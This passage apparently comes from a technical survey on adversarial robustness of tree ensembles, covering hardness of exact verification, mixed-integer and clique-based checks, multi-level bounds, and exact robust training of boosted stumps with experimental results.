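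The input has every feature equal to 0.5, exactly on the thresholds, and its label is −1. Since "true" means above 0.5, all the variables start as false. An attacker with any radius ε above zero can move each feature to either side of its threshold, and so choose any combination of true and false. If the starting point already makes $k$ clauses true, the answer to the MAX-2-SAT question is yes. If not, the ensemble classifies the input correctly, and the prediction is robust at radius ε exactly when no combination makes $k$ clauses true.

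A polynomial-time exact verifier would therefore solve MAX-2-SAT, even if it handled only trees with two splits and one tiny value of ε. No such verifier can exist unless P = NP. The exact check, which is easy when each tree has one split, is therefore hard in general when each tree has two.

The input in this argument is artificial because it lies on every threshold at once. If it lay a distance γ below them all, an attacker with ε smaller than γ could not cross any of them. In practice, the difficulty of checking depends less on the size of ε than on how many thresholds lie within ε of the input.

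Research on explaining predictions has led to the same result. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study whether a given set of features is enough to determine a prediction, whatever values the other features take. This is also a robustness check, in which the attacker can change only the other features, but without limit. They prove that this check remains hard for ensembles even when each tree has constant size. It follows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can turn every tree ensemble into a single equivalent tree, because the check takes only polynomial time on a single tree.

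### What the proof rests on since October 2026

NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method if P and NP differ, but it does not show that the time must grow exponentially. For that, researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under this hypothesis, solving 3-SAT with $N$ variables takes at least $2^{cN}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. The construction by Kantchelian and colleagues uses one feature per variable, so the hypothesis implies that the worst-case time to check an ensemble grows exponentially with the number of features.

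The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3-SAT faster than it allowed. Lance Fortnow gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post. For $N$ variables and $m$ clauses it is

$$(N + m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(N \log\log N / \sqrt{\log N})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $N$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables, along with a computer-checked proof. Lower bounds on the time needed to check tree ensembles can therefore no longer rest on the hypothesis. The arguments from 3-SAT and MAX-2-SAT above assume only P ≠ NP, which is still unproven.

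The new algorithms do not make verification faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The algorithms may not help in theory either, because the constructions above turn formulas into ensembles, while using a faster 3-SAT algorithm would require turning ensembles into formulas without adding too many variables. Fortnow notes that for two other NP problems, Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman, the known translations add too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

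### The exact check as a mixed-integer program

A hardness proof concerns the worst ensembles anyone could construct, and those produced by ordinary training may be easier to check. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore tried a commercial solver, Gurobi, on the mixed-integer program in their exact attack.

The program has two main kinds of variable. A predicate variable is 1 if a particular test, such as $x_2 \le 0.3$, is true for the altered input and 0 otherwise. Trees that contain the same test share one variable for it. A leaf variable is 1 if the altered input ends in that leaf and 0 otherwise.

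For the tree with three splits, let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ stand for the tests $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.3$ and $x_2 \le 0.6$. Let $q_1$ to $q_4$ stand for the four leaves in the order of the table, with the values +1, −1, +1 and −1. A further variable $b$ measures the ℓ∞ distance. The program is then:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise } \; & b \\
\text{subject to } \; & p_1 \le p_2, \\
& q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4 = 1, \\
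& q_1 + q_2 = p_0 = 1 - (q_3 + q_4), \\
& q_1 \le p_1 \le 1 - q_2, \\
& q_3 \le p_2 \le 1 - q_4, \\
& q_1 - q_2 + q_3 - q_4 \le 0, \\
& 0.15\,(1 - p_0) \le b, \\
& 0.4 - 0.1\,p_1 - 0.3\,p_2 \le b,
\end{aligned}$$

where $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ must be 0 or 1.

The constraint $p_1 \le p_2$ keeps the tests consistent, since a value that is at most 0.3 is also at most 0.6. In an ensemble, such constraints link the trees. In the two-tree example, they would stop the attacker from setting $x_2$ above 0.3 for one tree and below 0.1 for the other. The next four lines ensure that exactly one leaf is active and that it agrees with the tests on the path to it. The constraint after those requires the score to be zero or negative, so that the input counts as misclassified.

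The last two lines give the size of each change. The second feature needs no change if both tests are true, a change of 0.1 if only $x_2 \le 0.6$ is true, and a change of 0.4 if neither is. The solution is $p_0 = 1$, $p_1 = 0$ and $p_2 = 1$, with the second leaf active and $b = 0.1$, the same answer as before.

Only the predicate variables have to be declared as integers. Once they are fixed, the constraints force all but one leaf variable in each tree to be 0 and the remaining one to be 1, working down from the root. This leaves the solver with fewer variables to search over. The program grows only in proportion to the size of the ensemble. Extra constraints can also encode facts about the data. For example, if several yes-or-no features stand for the possible values of one category, a constraint can require exactly one of them to be "yes", so that the solver does not return an impossible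 record.

A solver usually begins by dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves a linear program that is faster to solve than the full problem. Its solution gives a lower bound on the distance. The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with a predicate fixed as true and the other with it fixed as false, and repeats the process on each. It abandons a branch when the lower bound there is at least as large as the distance of the best attack already found. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with every predicate.

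The linear program alone can give a very poor bound. In the example, it allows $p_1 = 0.5$, which puts the input half in the first leaf and half in the second. The score is then zero at a distance of 0.05, half the true radius. When Chen and colleagues used the linear program alone on a robustly trained model of the ten MNIST digits, the average bound was 0.019, compared with an exact average radius of 0.264. The linear program took 515 seconds per image, not much less than the 615 seconds for the exact answer.

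Solving the full program is practical for many ordinary models. Chen and colleagues needed 23 seconds per image on the 1,000-tree model that tells 2s from 6s. A breast-cancer model with four trees took only about a hundredth of a second per input, but a model with 300 deeper trees for HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, took 68 minutes. Robust training can also make the search longer, as it did for the 2-versus-6 model, whose robust version took 91.5 seconds per image.

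### Leaves as the vertices of a graph

Chen and colleagues used a graph as another way to describe the possible combinations of leaves. Each leaf within the attacker's reach is a vertex, and an edge connects two leaves if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so every edge connects leaves from different trees. A $K$-clique is a set of $K$ leaves in which every pair is connected by an edge. In an ensemble of $K$ trees, it contains exactly one leaf from each tree.

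For the two trees above and ε = 0.2, three leaves of the first tree and both leaves of the second are within reach. Five of the six possible pairs have an edge. The leaf with $x_2 > 0.3$ and the leaf with $x_2 \le 0.1$ have none, because they contradict each other, and this pair made the tree-wise bound too low. The lowest sum over the other five pairs is 0.5, the true worst-case margin.

With three or more trees, it is less obvious that the graph holds enough information. An edge shows only that two leaves have a point in common, while an attack needs a single point in all $K$ leaves. For most shapes, overlap between every pair doesn't guarantee a point common to all of them, as with three sticks laid in a triangle, which touch in pairs but have no point shared by all three.

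If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes share a common point. On a single feature, each leaf covers an interval, and the interval that starts furthest to the right starts at $L$. Every other interval starts at or before $L$ and overlaps this one, so it must extend beyond $L$. All the intervals therefore contain the stretch from $L$ to the nearest right-hand end. The same reasoning applies to each feature, and the common stretches together form a box that lies in every leaf. The set of allowed perturbations is also a box and overlaps every leaf in the graph, so the leaves also have a common point within the attacker's reach. The argument depends on axis-aligned splits. Trees that test several features at once can have slanted leaves, which may overlap in pairs without sharing a common point, like the sticks.

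Each $K$-clique therefore corresponds to a combination of outputs that an attacker can really cause, and the exact check comes down to finding the clique with the lowest margin. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the time this takes for $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features:

$$\min\{\, O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d) \,\}.$$

The term $n^K$ counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The other term reflects the geometry. All the trees together have at most $K(n-1)$ thresholds, so they cut the range of each feature into at most $Kn$ pieces and the whole space into at most $(Kn)^d$ small boxes, with a constant score on each. (The extra factor of 2 comes from the theorem about graphs of boxes that Chen and colleagues use.)

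The limit is polynomial in $n$ if either the number of trees or the number of features is fixed. This is consistent with the MAX-2-SAT argument, where each tree has only three leaves but the numbers of trees and features both grow with the formula. The limit can still be very large for ordinary ensembles. It is manageable for a breast-cancer model with four trees of depth 6, where $n^K$ is at most about 17 million. But for the diabetes model with 20 trees and eight features, $n^K$ is about $10^{30}$ and $(2Kn)^d$ is about $7 \times 10^{24}$.

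Later work examined whether the number of trees has to appear in the exponent. In *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) give algorithms for several explanation problems on majority-vote ensembles. These algorithms take polynomial time for each fixed number of trees, but the power rises as trees are added. They and Bassan and colleagues also prove that these problems are at least as hard, in a precise sense, as finding a clique of a given size in a graph. Most complexity theorists believe that no algorithm for finding cliques can keep the power constant as the clique size grows. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied the stronger claim that trying all $n^k$ sets of $k$ vertices is close to the best possible method. That claim has lost its support, but it could still be true, as Computational Complexity points out about results of this kind.

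Bassan and colleagues conclude from this that an ensemble of a few deep trees is easier to analyse than one of many shallow trees. Restricting where the thresholds may lie can also make checking easier. According to *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), if the thresholds in different trees are far enough apart that an attacker can exploit each feature in at most one tree, an exact check takes only polynomial time for majority votes.

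### Merging the trees a few at a time

For ensembles with hundreds of trees, Chen and colleagues stop short of the exact answer. Their multi-level algorithm begins with the tree-wise bound and removes contradictions in stages:

1. Discard every leaf that is more than ε away from the input.
2. Divide the trees into small groups, of two to four trees in the experiments.
3. Within each group, list all the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. Replace each combination with a single new leaf, whose box is the overlap and whose value is the sum of the old values.
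4. Take the worst new leaf in each group and add up these values to get a lower bound on the worst-case margin.
5. To improve the bound, treat each group as one large tree and repeat from step 2.

Step 3 takes little computation because of the property of boxes proved above. To add a leaf from a third tree to a pair of overlapping leaves, the algorithm compares it only with the box where the pair overlaps, rather than with each leaf. The new leaves are boxes too, so the same procedure works at every level.

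The bound is valid at every stage, so one can stop after any level and still have a proof. This is because the algorithm ignores contradictions between different groups, which can only give the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has. Each merger removes some of this extra freedom. When only one group is left, the bound equals the exact worst-case margin, but reaching that point can take exponential time. In the two-tree example, a single merger raises the bound from −1.5 to the exact value of 0.5.

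A more careful version of step 4 arranges the groups in a row and finds the worst chain of leaves in which each leaf overlaps the next, which excludes contradictory leaves in neighbouring groups. On the ordinary 2-versus-6 model, this raised the average certified radius from 0.046 to 0.050, compared with an exact value of 0.057, and took about four times as long.

### How close the bounds come

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on boosted models for nine datasets, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. For each input, they used a ten-step binary search to find the largest ε the algorithm could certify. The table compares the average of these ε values with the exact average from the mixed-integer program. Webspam is a dataset for detecting spam web pages, and Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing. The robust models were trained with the four-case split score.

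| Model | Trees | Exact radius | Certified radius | Ratio | Time per input, exact | Time per input, multi-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer, ordinary | 4 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.99 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.86 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| webspam, ordinary | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.66 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |
| HIGGS, ordinary | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 0.79 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
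| MNIST, robust | 200 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 0.96 | 615 s | 12.6 s |
| Fashion-MNIST, robust | 200 | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.78 | 41 min | 18.0 s |

The algorithm saves the most time where the exact method is slowest. It was about 3,000 times faster on HIGGS, but only about three times faster on the small diabetes model. For the robust MNIST model, it certified an average radius of 0.253 out of a possible 0.264 in about a fiftieth of the exact method's time. It used two levels of pairwise merging, so it never analyzed more than four trees together. At a fixed ε of 0.2, it certified 78% of the test images.

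The ratios for HIGGS and the two image datasets are less exact because the mixed-integer program was so slow there that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs, while the certified radius is an average over 500. On webspam, they used the same 500 inputs for both methods, and the certified radius was only 0.66 of the exact one, the lowest of the nine ratios. The chain version of the bound raised this only to 0.67 and took about eight times as long.

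Robust training did not reliably make the bounds tighter. The ratio was higher for the robust models than for the ordinary ones on five datasets and lower on four. On 2 versus 6 it rose from 0.81 to 0.98, but on covtype, a dataset of forest types, it fell from 0.79 to 0.70. The four-case score was designed to make splits harder to attack and does not account for how easy the trees' combined behaviour is to bound.

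The method works for any box of allowed changes, including boxes with unequal sides. Chen and colleagues used this to look for the largest range over which changing a single pixel of an image, with all others fixed, provably leaves the prediction the same. For many pixels, this was the whole range from black to white. In the ordinary model, however, the algorithm could certify only a very small change for some pixels. Such pixels were much less prominent in the robust model.

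## Exact worst-case training of boosted stumps (2019)

Each tree in a stump ensemble has a single split, so no tree combines two features. Andriushchenko and Hein used this property to compute the ensemble's worst-case margin exactly, in little more time than it takes to sort the thresholds. They then trained ensembles on the exact robust loss. In slides for a talk on the work, they note that both had previously been possible only for linear classifiers.

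The linear case already contains the main idea. A linear classifier has the score $F(x) = \sum_k a_k x_k + c$. Under ℓ∞, the attacker does best to move every feature by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin, so the worst-case margin is

$$yF(x) - \varepsilon \sum_k |a_k|.$$

Each feature contributes its own loss of margin, so the attacker can choose the worst change to each feature independently. A sum of stumps is additive in the same way, but each feature contributes through a step function instead of a linear one.

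### The worst case, one feature at a time

Let $S_k$ be the set of stumps that split feature $k$. Their sum depends on that feature alone:

$$g_k(x_k) = \sum_{s \in S_k} \left( w_l^{(s)} + w_r^{(s)} \, \mathbb{1}[x_k \ge b_s] \right), \qquad F(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} g_k(x_k).$$

Since an ℓ∞ attacker can change each feature independently, the attacker can put every feature at its own worst value at the same time, and the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the minima:

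$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} G_k(x, y), \qquad G_k(x,y) = \min_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} \, y\, g_k(x_k + \delta_k).$$

The search over a $d$-dimensional box reduces to $d$ searches over intervals because the model is additive across features and the attacker has a separate limit for each feature. Deeper trees are generally not additive in this way, and most other norms make the features share one limit. *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that exactly verifying the robustness of stump ensembles under a shared limit is NP-complete for every finite $p$ above zero.

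An ensemble of three stumps on two features shows how the calculation works.

| Stump | Feature | Threshold | Output below | Output from the threshold upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| B | $x_1$ | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| C | $x_2$ | 0.3 | +0.05 | +0.5 |

The input is $x = (0.5, 0.4)$, with label +1. Without an attack, the stumps return 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5, so the margin is 1.5. At ε = 0.2, the attacker can move $x_1$ anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and $x_2$ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The two thresholds on $x_1$ divide its range into three pieces:

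| Position of $x_1$ | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 0.3 to just below 0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0.1 |
| from 0.4 to just below 0.6 | +0.6 | +0.4 | 1.0 |
| from 0.6 to 0.7 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The lowest sum is 0.1. On $x_2$, the attacker's best choice is a value below 0.3, where stump C returns 0.05. The exact worst-case margin is therefore 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, which the attacker reaches at, for example, (0.35, 0.25). The margin is positive, so the prediction is certified.

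Attacking each stump separately gives a different answer. The worst outputs are −0.3 for A, −0.2 for B and 0.05 for C, which add up to −0.45, so this stump-wise bound does not certify the input. But no input can produce both of the first two outputs, because A returns −0.3 only if $x_1$ is below 0.4 and B returns −0.2 only if $x_1$ is at least 0.6. The three stumps together never give any input a negative score, however large ε is.

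The bound is too low here because A rises along $x_1$ while B falls. If both rose, the attacker could reach the worst output of both by moving left. In general, the stump-wise bound is exact for an input if, on every feature, all the steps within the attacker's reach go in the same direction.

### Sorting the thresholds

For a single input, the exact check works as follows:

1. For each feature $k$ that the ensemble uses, compute $y\,g_k$ at the left end of the interval, $x_k - \varepsilon$.
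2. Collect the thresholds on that feature that lie above $x_k - \varepsilon$ and no higher than $x_k + \varepsilon$, merge any that are equal, and sort the rest.
3. Go through them from left to right. At each threshold, add $y w_r$ for the stump there, and keep the lowest total so far.
4. Add up the lowest totals of all the features. The prediction is robust exactly when the result is positive.

On $x_1$ in the example, the total starts at 0.1, rises by 0.9 to 1.0 when $x_1$ passes A's threshold, and falls by 0.6 to 0.4 at B's. The calculation uses each stump once, so the work apart from sorting is proportional to the number of stumps. Sorting up to $T$ thresholds takes $O(T \log T)$ steps, so the whole check for one input does too.

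The same routine also finds the smallest change to an input that alters its prediction, which requires a mixed-integer program for general ensembles. As ε grows, the worst-case margin can change only when ε reaches one of the $T$ distances from the input to a threshold. Trying them in ascending order until the margin is no longer positive gives the exact answer in $O(T^2 \log T)$ steps. Andriushchenko and Hein did this for stump ensembles that classify pairs of MNIST digits. For ordinary stumps, the smallest changes were tiny or even invisible. For stumps trained at ε = 0.3, they were usually slightly larger than 0.3 and appeared where one would expect ink from the other digit.

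The robustness check remains exact with more than two classes. If each class $c$ has its own stump ensemble $F_c$ and the highest score determines the prediction, an input of class $y$ is robust if $F_y - F_c$ stays positive for every other class. Each difference is a sum of stumps, so ten classes require nine runs of the same algorithm. Exact training is harder to extend because a single altered input affects the losses of all the class ensembles. Andriushchenko and Hein bound the sum of these losses by letting the attacker choose a separate change for each class, and they leave exact training for this case open.

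### Adding a stump

Each new stump has a threshold $b$ on some feature $j$ and weights $w_l$ and $w_r$. To choose them well, the boosting algorithm has to compute how the stump would affect every training point's worst-case margin.

For training point $i$, the features other than $j$ contribute a fixed amount, $A_i = \sum_{k \ne j} G_k(x_i, y_i)$. On feature $j$, the attacker can put the point below $b$ or at $b$ and above. Let $h_i^L$ and $h_i^R$ be the lowest values of $y_i g_j$ that the existing stumps allow on the left and on the right, within the attacker's reach. The sorted pass that computes $G_j$ also finds these. The new worst-case margin is then

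$$M_i(w_l, w_r) = A_i + y_i w_l + \min\{\, h_i^L,\; h_i^R + y_i w_r \,\}.$$

If the point's whole interval lies on one side of $b$, only the term for that side remains.

Suppose that boosting adds a stump D on $x_1$ with threshold 0.5 to the three stumps above. For the example input, $A = 0.05$. Below 0.5, the lowest sum of A and B is 0.1, and from 0.5 upwards it is 0.4. The new margin is therefore

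$$0.05 + w_l + \min\{0.1,\; 0.4 + w_r\}.$$

The attacker prefers the left side unless $w_r$ is below −0.3. If D returns 0.2 below its threshold and −0.1 above, then $w_l = 0.2$ and $w_r = -0.3$, and the worst-case margin rises from 0.15 to 0.35. The stump-wise bound, however, falls from −0.45 to −0.55 because it adds D's worst output, −0.1. For this point, D would therefore reduce the exact training loss but increase the loss computed from the bound.

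With this formula, the algorithm avoids the exponential search that Chen and colleagues had to approximate. As in Treant, the attacker moves only after the weights are fixed, so the best attack on each point does not depend on the other points. For stumps, the calculation also includes the attack's full effect on the earlier stumps in the ensemble.

### Why the two weights have a single best value

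For a given feature and threshold, the training loss is the sum of $L(M_i(w_l, w_r))$ over all points. Andriushchenko and Hein prove that this sum is jointly convex in the two weights for any convex, decreasing loss $L$. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a simple downhill search cannot get stuck at a worse one.

To see why, take two pairs of weights, $u$ and $v$, and a mixture $\lambda u + (1-\lambda) v$ with λ between 0 and 1. Once the attacker has settled on an altered input, the margin is a constant plus a linear function of the weights. Its value for the mixture is therefore the same mixture of its values for $u$ and $v$, and neither of these can be lower than the worst case for its own weights. This holds for the input that is worst for the mixture, too, so

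$$M_i(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v) \;\ge\; \lambda M_i(u) + (1-\lambda) M_i(v).$$

In other words, $M_i$ is concave. Since $L$ is decreasing, applying it reverses the inequality, and the convexity of $L$ gives the second step:

$$L\big(M_i(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v)\big) \le L\big(\lambda M_i(u) + (1-\lambda)M_i(v)\big) \le \lambda L(M_i(u)) + (1-\lambda)L(M_i(v)).$$

This is the definition of convexity for one point's loss, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

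Andriushchenko and Hein find the minimum by coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time while holding the other fixed. With the exponential loss, the best $w_l$ for a given $w_r$ has a closed form. The weight $w_l$ applies on both sides of the threshold, so it has no influence on which side the attacker picks. If $P$ and $N$ are the total robust losses of the positive and negative points at $w_l = 0$, the total loss is

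$$P e^{-w_l} + N e^{w_l}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad w_l = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \frac{P}{N}.$$

There is no such formula for $w_r$, because changing it can make the attacker switch sides. The algorithm uses bisection instead. It checks whether the loss is rising or falling at the middle of an interval, keeps the half that contains the minimum, and repeats.

Minimizing a convex function one variable at a time can get stuck where the function is not differentiable. Here, those points lie where the attacker switches sides of the split, which depends on $w_r$ alone, so if changing either weight by itself cannot lower the loss, the pair is the true minimum.

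If all the points on one side of a threshold have the same label, the loss keeps falling as the output there grows, so the best weight is infinite. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore clip each stump's outputs to between −1 and 1, a limit they chose on validation data, and found that this also helped prevent overfitting. The clipped weights are not necessarily the best pair within these limits.

### Choosing the threshold, and the cost

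The loss is not convex in the threshold $b$, so the algorithm tries a list of candidates. Suppose first that no earlier stump splits feature $j$. The loss of a training point can then change only when $b$ enters or leaves the interval from $x_{ij} - \varepsilon$ to $x_{ij} + \varepsilon$. If $b$ is just outside this interval, the attacker cannot move the point across the threshold, so the point's loss is never higher than if $b$ were just inside. The algorithm therefore needs to try only values just below $x_{ij} - \varepsilon$ and just above $x_{ij} + \varepsilon$, which gives at most $2n$ candidates for $n$ training points.

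When several neighbouring candidates tie, Andriushchenko and Hein take the middle of the tied range. This can leave the points on both sides more room than ε requires.

The paper uses the same list of candidate values for $b$ when earlier stumps already split the feature. In that case the loss can also change as $b$ passes an earlier threshold, so a complete search would have to try those thresholds too, which adds at most $T$ values.

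For each candidate, the algorithm computes $h_i^L$ and $h_i^R$ for all $n$ points, which takes up to $O(T \log T)$ steps per point. With $2n$ candidates, that makes $O(n^2 T \log T)$ steps per feature. The algorithm repeats this for every feature and adds the stump with the lowest total robust loss.

A NeurIPS reviewer worried that the factor $n^2$ would rule out very large datasets and asked for something faster. The published algorithm still has this factor. In practice, repeated values shorten the list of candidates. A pixel with 256 grey levels gives at most 512 candidates, however many images there are.

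### An optimal step does not make an optimal ensemble

Apart from the cut-off and the missing candidates, each new stump is the best possible addition to the existing ones. It cannot raise the robust loss on the training data, since a stump with both weights at zero would leave the loss unchanged. But the resulting ensemble of $T$ stumps is generally not the best ensemble of that size.

Suppose features 2 and 3 are each high for half of the points, independently of each other, and a label is +1 exactly when both are high. Feature 1 is high for 95% of the positive points and 5% of the negative ones. All values lie far from the thresholds, so ε has no effect. The best single stump uses feature 1, and boosting picks it first. Whichever stump boosting adds second, some points remain misclassified, even though a stump on feature 2 and a stump on feature 3 would together classify every point correctly.

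By the same proof as before, the robust loss is jointly convex in the weights of all the stumps if the thresholds are fixed. One could therefore readjust the old weights along with the new ones, although boosting leaves the old weights unchanged.

### Results on eight datasets

Andriushchenko and Hein compared several ways of training stumps on eight two-class problems. Three use tabular data (breast-cancer, diabetes and cod-rna). The other five use images, with two pairs of MNIST digits, sandals versus sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, and two pairs of road signs (speed limit 100 versus roadworks, and speed limit 30 versus 70). They held back 20% of the training data to choose the number of stumps, up to 300. The table gives test errors in per cent, with the exact robust error in the last five columns.

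| Dataset | ε | Test error, ordinary → exact loss | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Four-case score | Stump-wise bound | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 2.9 → 5.1 | 98.5 | 15.3 | 16.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7 → 27.3 | 54.5 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 33.1 | 31.8 |
| cod-rna | 0.025 | 4.7 → 11.2 | 42.8 | 26.1 | 23.2 | 22.4 | 22.6 |
| MNIST 1 versus 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 85.4 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
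| MNIST 2 versus 6 | 0.3 | 1.7 → 3.0 | 99.9 | 22.5 | 13.9 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| sandals versus sneakers | 0.1 | 2.4 → 5.7 | 100 | 16.3 | 22.2 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| signs, 100 versus roadworks | 8/255 | 1.1 → 2.0 | 9.9 | 7.7 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| signs, 30 versus 70 | 8/255 | 11.3 → 12.9 | 53.7 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 26.9 | 27.6 |

On breast-cancer, an attacker could make the ordinary ensemble wrong on 135 of the 137 test cases. Training on the exact loss reduced this to 15. On the digits 2 and 6, the exact robust error fell from 99.9% to 9.2%. But training on the exact loss also raised the ordinary test error on all eight datasets, most of all on cod-rna, where it more than doubled.

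The exact loss also gave a lower robust error than adversarial training on every dataset. It beat the four-case score of Chen and colleagues on seven of the eight. On diabetes it was worse by 1.3 points, which is two patients out of 154. On the road signs for 100 and roadworks, stumps trained with the four-case score were easier to fool than stumps trained the ordinary way.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of exactness, because Andriushchenko and Hein also used a different loss function from Chen and colleagues and limited the outputs. They name both as possible reasons their ensembles grew larger. Their best model for 2 versus 6 had 83 stumps, while the best four-case model had 40. Some of the robust models are much smaller. The breast-cancer model has two stumps, and the diabetes model is a single threshold on one measurement.

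The exact check took 48 milliseconds for all 1,990 test images of 2s and 6s, compared with 14.5 seconds for a mixed-integer program. Across the eight datasets, it was 45 to 5,655 times faster. The largest speedup was on cod-rna, where it checked 271,617 inputs in 69 milliseconds and the solver took six and a half minutes. These solver times would be acceptable for testing a finished stump ensemble, but the difference matters more in training, which must compute the worst case for every training point at each candidate threshold, on every feature and in every round.

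### Does exact training beat training on a bound?

Training on the stump-wise bound is simpler because the algorithm can ignore how stumps on the same feature interact. Training on the exact loss gave a lower robust error on three datasets, a higher one on four, and the same one on breast-cancer. Training on the exact loss also took about four times as long on average.

The count makes the exact loss look slightly worse than it was, because its wins were larger than its defeats. It did worse by at most 0.7 points, on the signs for 30 and 70 (about seven of 930 images), and by about two images on the digits 2 and 6. It did better by 2.2 points on the signs for 100 and roadworks (about 30 images) and by 1.0 point on the shoes. Averaged over the eight datasets, the exact robust error was 15.4% with the exact loss, 15.8% with the bound and 19.0% with the four-case score. Only one training run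 per dataset was reported for each method, so the 0.4-point difference between the exact loss and the bound is too small to establish that exact training is better.

An exact objective may not give better results than a looser bound. The algorithm still minimises the exponential loss as a proxy for the number of errors, and it does so on the training data, one stump at a time.

The stump-wise bound was also already close to the exact robust error. It overstated that error by at most 2.1 points for ordinary stumps and at most 0.7 for stumps trained on the exact loss. The bound is exact wherever the steps within reach on each feature go the same way. The small gaps suggest that this is true for most inputs, or that opposing steps are seldom large enough to matter. Training on the bound may also encourage steps to go the same way, since a step that opposes its neighbours, like stump D's, makes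 the bound worse.

Using a training loss that is never lower than the loss an attacker can cause seems to matter more. The bound has this property and, like the exact loss, it beat the four-case score on seven of the eight datasets. This is useful for deeper trees, where an exact loss is infeasible but a tree-wise bound is still quick to compute.

### The objection that stumps are too simple

One NeurIPS reviewer of Andriushchenko and Hein's paper called stumps "quite a restricted class of tree ensembles" and asked why their robustness was important. The reviewer found the theory novel and interesting but not especially deep, because it all follows from the fact that each stump depends on one feature. The submitted version lacked a comparison with the four-case method or with adversarial training. The reviewer also suspected that a mixed-integer program might be fast enough for stumps.

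Andriushchenko and Hein replied with new experiments that compared their method with earlier ones. The reviewer raised the score to 6 and asked for a fuller case for stumps, for example that people can interpret them. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, singled out the reply for how well it had answered one of the most negative reviewers. The published paper adds that stumps were part of the original AdaBoost experiments and have been used for real-time face detection.

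There is a good case that boosted stumps are interpretable. One step-shaped graph per feature fully describes a sum of stumps, and anyone can read from the graph how much a change in that feature raises or lowers the score.

But the reply does not remove the restriction itself. In a sum of functions of single features, the effect of one feature can never depend on the value of another. Take two sensors that each read 0 or 1, and an alarm that should go off only when they disagree. Any sum of stumps satisfies

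$$F(0,1) + F(1,0) = F(0,0) + F(1,1),$$

so the score cannot be positive for both inputs on the left and negative for both on the right. No number of stumps and no choice of weights can represent this rule, while a single tree with three splits can. The restriction also had a cost on real data: on seven of the eight datasets, boosted trees of depth 4, trained on the tree-wise bound, had a lower exact robust error than the stumps trained on the exact loss.

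## Training boosted trees on a bound of the worst-case loss (2019)

Unlike a stump, a deeper tree can split on several features. Finding the worst-case perturbation for a sum of deeper trees therefore no longer separates into one problem per feature, and training on the exact robust loss would take far too long. Andriushchenko and Hein instead train on an upper bound of that loss, which they get by letting the adversary choose a different perturbation for each tree.

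### The tree-wise bound

For an ensemble $F = \sum_t f_t$, the bound is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} yF(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y f_t(x+\delta) \;=:\; \tilde{G}(x,y).$$

On the left, the attacker has to use one perturbation against all the trees, while on the right the attacker may use a different one for each. Since the attacker could still pick the same one every time, the right-hand side is never larger. If $\tilde{G}(x,y)$ is positive, the prediction is provably robust.

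Computing each minimum on the right takes one pass through a tree, much like the exact check of a single tree. The pass follows both branches of a split if the perturbation can move the input across the threshold, and it keeps the lowest value of $y$ times the leaf's output. A tree of depth $D$ has at most $2^D$ leaves, so the bound for 148 trees of depth 4 needs at most 2,368 leaf visits and no search through combinations of leaves.

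Andriushchenko and Hein leave this bound unchanged and train the ensemble to do well on it, whereas Chen and colleagues tighten it by merging trees.

Because the loss falls as the margin rises, $L(\tilde{G}(x,y))$ is an upper bound on the robust loss. When boosting adds a tree $f$, the bound becomes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(y(F+f)(x+\delta)\big) \;\le\; L\Big(\tilde{G}(x,y) + \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big).$$

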